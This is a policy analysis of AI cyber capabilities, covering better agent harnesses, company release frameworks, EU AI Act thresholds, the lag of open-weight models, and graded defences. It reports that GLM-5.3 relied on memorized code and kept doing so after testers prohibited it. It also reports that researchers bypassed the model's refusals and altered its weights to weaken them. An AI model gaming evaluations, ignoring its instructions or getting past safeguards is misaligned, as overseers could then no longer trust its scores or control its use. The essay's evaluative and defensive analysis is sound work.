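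Retesting a released model when better harnesses appear avoids having to predict them. Riegler and colleagues describe AgentFlow, a system that searches for better harnesses automatically. Using an open-weight model and 192 GPUs for a week, it found ten previously unknown vulnerabilities in a widely used browser, two of them critical. A test of the same model in an ordinary harness could easily have missed this ability. But retesting requires staff and computing for every old model still in use. It is also of limited help once the weights are public, because nobody can recall the copies, whereas the developer of a closed model can tighten its safeguards or withdraw it.

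More testing can also produce scores that are too high. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes how Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs examined, the model had used code it memorized in training. Memorizing the original code makes a planted change easier to spot, but it would not help the model find a flaw that had always been there. The model repeatedly reproduced memorized code even when Irregular prohibited it from doing so. Retesting with old public tasks may therefore measure memory as well as skill.

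### What the companies' frameworks require

The leading developers have anticipated some of these problems in their voluntary release frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires testers to approximate what a capable attacker could get from a model. They should use the best available harness and a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, and should fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights. A major change in how people can use the model, such as access to fine-tuning, can require a new assessment. The framework doesn't specify how much margin to leave for harnesses that don't exist yet.

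Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated, even if the developer had not used much more computation. Testers also had to forecast how much the results might change with further improvements before the next assessment. Anthropic then rewrote the policy around periodic Risk Reports. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed for new tests after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Later versions use alert thresholds, which are meant to give warning if a model might reach a dangerous level before the next tests. These thresholds provide a safety margin, and it is difficult here too to decide how large the margin should be.

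Fixed intervals between tests may be too long for security work. Z.ai went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in about two months, and a playbook like EvoHunt's can change an agent's results as soon as somebody downloads it.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical, its highest level of security risk, and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI rated the model Critical in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, and began a limited release two days later. The public version refuses advanced security requests, and only a small group of testers has access to the model's full abilities.

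Once a model has the highest rating, nobody has to forecast whether a better harness will raise it past another threshold. Safety then depends on the controls, because anyone who gets past them can add a better harness to a model that is already very capable. If developers underestimate later gains in a model just below a threshold, they could release it without those controls.

### Where European rules draw the line

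The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models. According to European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. General-purpose models start at about 10²³ training operations under the guidelines, so even for the smallest of them, the modification would have to use more than about 3.3 × 10²² operations.

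The kind of fine-tuning described in the preceding sections falls far below the lowest threshold. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, eight hours on one H100 GPU amounted to at most about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a thousandth of that threshold. One H100 would need about a year at its theoretical top speed to reach it. If the original is a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most powerful models, the threshold is at least a hundred times higher. A new harness or playbook uses no training computation, so the rule does not cover it.

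The threshold sensibly spares small companies that adapt a model for customer service, but it is a poor measure of changes in security ability, because small changes can have large effects. The original provider still has duties. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model with systemic risk, evaluate it and restrict its availability. These powers are less useful against a modified open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

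Riegler and colleagues argue that the duty to assess a system should fall on whoever controls it, shapes its behaviour and can foresee what it will do. In their experiments, that was the harness builder, who does not fit the Act's roles of provider, deployer, distributor or importer. Their proposal would cover a company that sells an automated attack tool, but it would be harder to apply to a volunteer who publishes a general programming harness that someone else later adapts for break-ins.

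In June 2026, a US export-control order suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to comply. Anthropic believed the government issued the order because of a method for getting past the safeguards, which mostly consisted of asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company replied that other public models could find the same flaws without it. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after CAISI had tested the safeguards. The dispute was partly about measurement, because there was no agreed way to compare what the method added with what people could already do.

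### How quickly open-weight models follow

Restricting a model is useful only until attackers can get something similar elsewhere. Estimates of how long that takes range from about four to eight months.

| Source | Comparison | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, cited by Lbath and colleagues | GLM-5.3 and the best US models | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models | 4 to 7 months |
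| Lbath and colleagues | Scores on 12 security benchmarks | About 8 months (5.4 to 10.0) |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier. The gap seems to have narrowed since then. On AISI's narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, but on a simulated company network it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

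These tests may underestimate the open models, because AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from them. The open models are also cheap to run. A 100-million-token attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so someone could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help only with attacks that DeepSeek has some chance of completing.

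Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench's browser-engine bugs (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Claude Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). A difference of six could easily be chance. ExploitBench supplies the bugs, so the result doesn't measure the ability to find them.

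By then, closed models had also improved. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, well behind Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at 78.0%. Open-weight models can therefore match an older restricted model and still trail the best closed models. But attackers don't need the best model if an older model's ability is enough for their targets.

Z.ai added safeguards, including training the model to refuse malicious tasks, and held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. They also altered the weights to weaken the model's refusals, and the model kept most of its normal abilities. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that restricted models are safer, but Irregular also found that GLM-5.3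 refused none of 13 attack scenarios and completed three of them at least once.

### What defenders can do with a few months

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, through which it plans to widen access to Astra and relax some of its security restrictions for participants. The argument for both is that a head start of a few months is useful if defenders repair software before attackers can search it equally well.

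How much defenders can repair depends on how quickly they work. In measurements so far, vendors have typically taken 96 to 119 days to fix a reported flaw, and automatic updates have taken another 27 days to reach half of the vulnerable machines. At that pace, a flaw found on the first day of a four-month lead would still be open on most machines when the lead ended. With an eight-month lead, defenders could search for about three months and still have updates on half the machines before the lead ended. If every vendor fixed flaws as quickly as Chrome's developers fix those credited to AI, even a four-month lead would leave more than two months for searching.

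So far, finding flaws has gone faster than fixing them. By early November 2026, maintainers had fixed only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Lbath and colleagues recommend that organisations with early access search their most exposed code first.

Restricting access also shuts out some defenders. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, rather than a few closed-model companies controlling them. This objection is serious because volunteers maintain much of the software that large companies use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable security models. Registering is easier for a company with a legal department than for one person maintaining a library in their spare time.

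Developers can address part of this problem by searching for vulnerabilities in small projects' code for them, as Trail of Bits did with OpenAI's models. They can also give more people access gradually while the restriction is still useful. Releasing the weights gives everyone access at once, including people no access programme would admit, and developers cannot undo it.

### Publishing data, harnesses and playbooks

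Researchers face a smaller version of the same decision when they consider publishing what made an agent better. Weaker models often gain the most from better tools, so publication may mainly help people without access to the strongest models, including both volunteers and criminals with a single graphics card.

One argument for publishing the harness and training examples is that without them, outsiders cannot tell whether an improvement came from a better method, a larger budget or test answers that leaked into the training data. Defenders can also use a published discovery tool on code they are able to repair. Withholding the tool may achieve little if similar ones are already available. EvoHunt's playbooks cost little to produce, and attackers have already used ready-made open-source harnesses. Anyone willing to pay for a few weeks of computing could probably make something comparable.

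The argument against publishing a playbook is that many attackers never develop one themselves. Developing even a cheap one requires a set of solved cases, a way to score attempts and someone who knows how to run the experiment. Publication gives everyone the playbook without those requirements. It also can't be undone, and a playbook that adds little to today's weak models may add more to next year's.

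These arguments apply differently to different materials. A page of advice to confirm findings before reporting them would be easy to recreate and mostly helps maintainers. Thousands of working practice environments, with a reliable verifier for complete exploits, would be expensive to build and would let someone train a model directly for attack. Researchers can publish their results and evaluation methods while sharing the environments and verifier only with people they have checked, though this slows independent replication.

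Riegler and colleagues describe a scale from 0 to 4 that Anthropic proposed for rating ways around its safeguards. A method scores 0 if a public tool produces an equivalent result in a reasonable time, in an equivalent harness and without extra expert help. Researchers could apply the same test before releasing a tool. The result can be misleading when many small releases combine, because each may add almost nothing to the one before.

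### Which defences have evidence behind them

If restrictions last only months, defenders need measures that still work after attackers have capable models. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 such measures. A strong grade requires a confirmed security improvement in organisations that use the measure, and a moderate grade requires a measured result on real software. Neither grade can be based on a vendor's evidence alone. The table shows nine of the measures.

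| Measure | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe programming languages | Strong | Memory errors fell from 76% to under 20% of Android's vulnerabilities |
| Removing exposed code | Moderate | Tailored Linux kernels exposed 50% to 85% less code to attack |
| Separating parts of a program | Moderate | Reports of one type of bypass in Chrome fell from 9 to 2 in six months |
| AI-written patches with human review | Moderate | Maintainers merged 69% of one programme's patches |
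| Automatic updates of borrowed code | Moderate | Projects accepted 65% of the updates, and 3% broke the build |
| Installing updates by default | Moderate | Half of vulnerable machines updated in 27 days instead of 41 |
| Mathematical proofs written with AI | Weak | One vendor proved that 239 entry points would not crash on inputs of limited size |
| Intrusion detection with AI | Weak | A vendor reported 80% precision, but one test missed at least 40% of attack alerts |
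| Access controls on models | Weak | Companies check identities, with no measured effect on misuse |

A measure with a weak grade may still work. Memory-safe languages have had years to produce results, while identity checks for security models are new and their successes are hard to see, because a criminal who gives up at registration leaves no record of the attack that was prevented. Still, an organisation deciding where to spend money has better reason to rely on the measures near the top of the table. Several of them remove flaws or limit the damage from those that remain, which helps whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent.

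No study behind the grades tested a measure against an attacker using a language model. Lee and Brumley's browser-engine tests come close, because V8's internal sandbox separates parts of a program. The sandbox stopped nearly every model available to the public in May 2026, but Mythos Preview often got past it. By September, an open-weight model was building complete exploits for the same set of bugs about as often as Mythos Preview.
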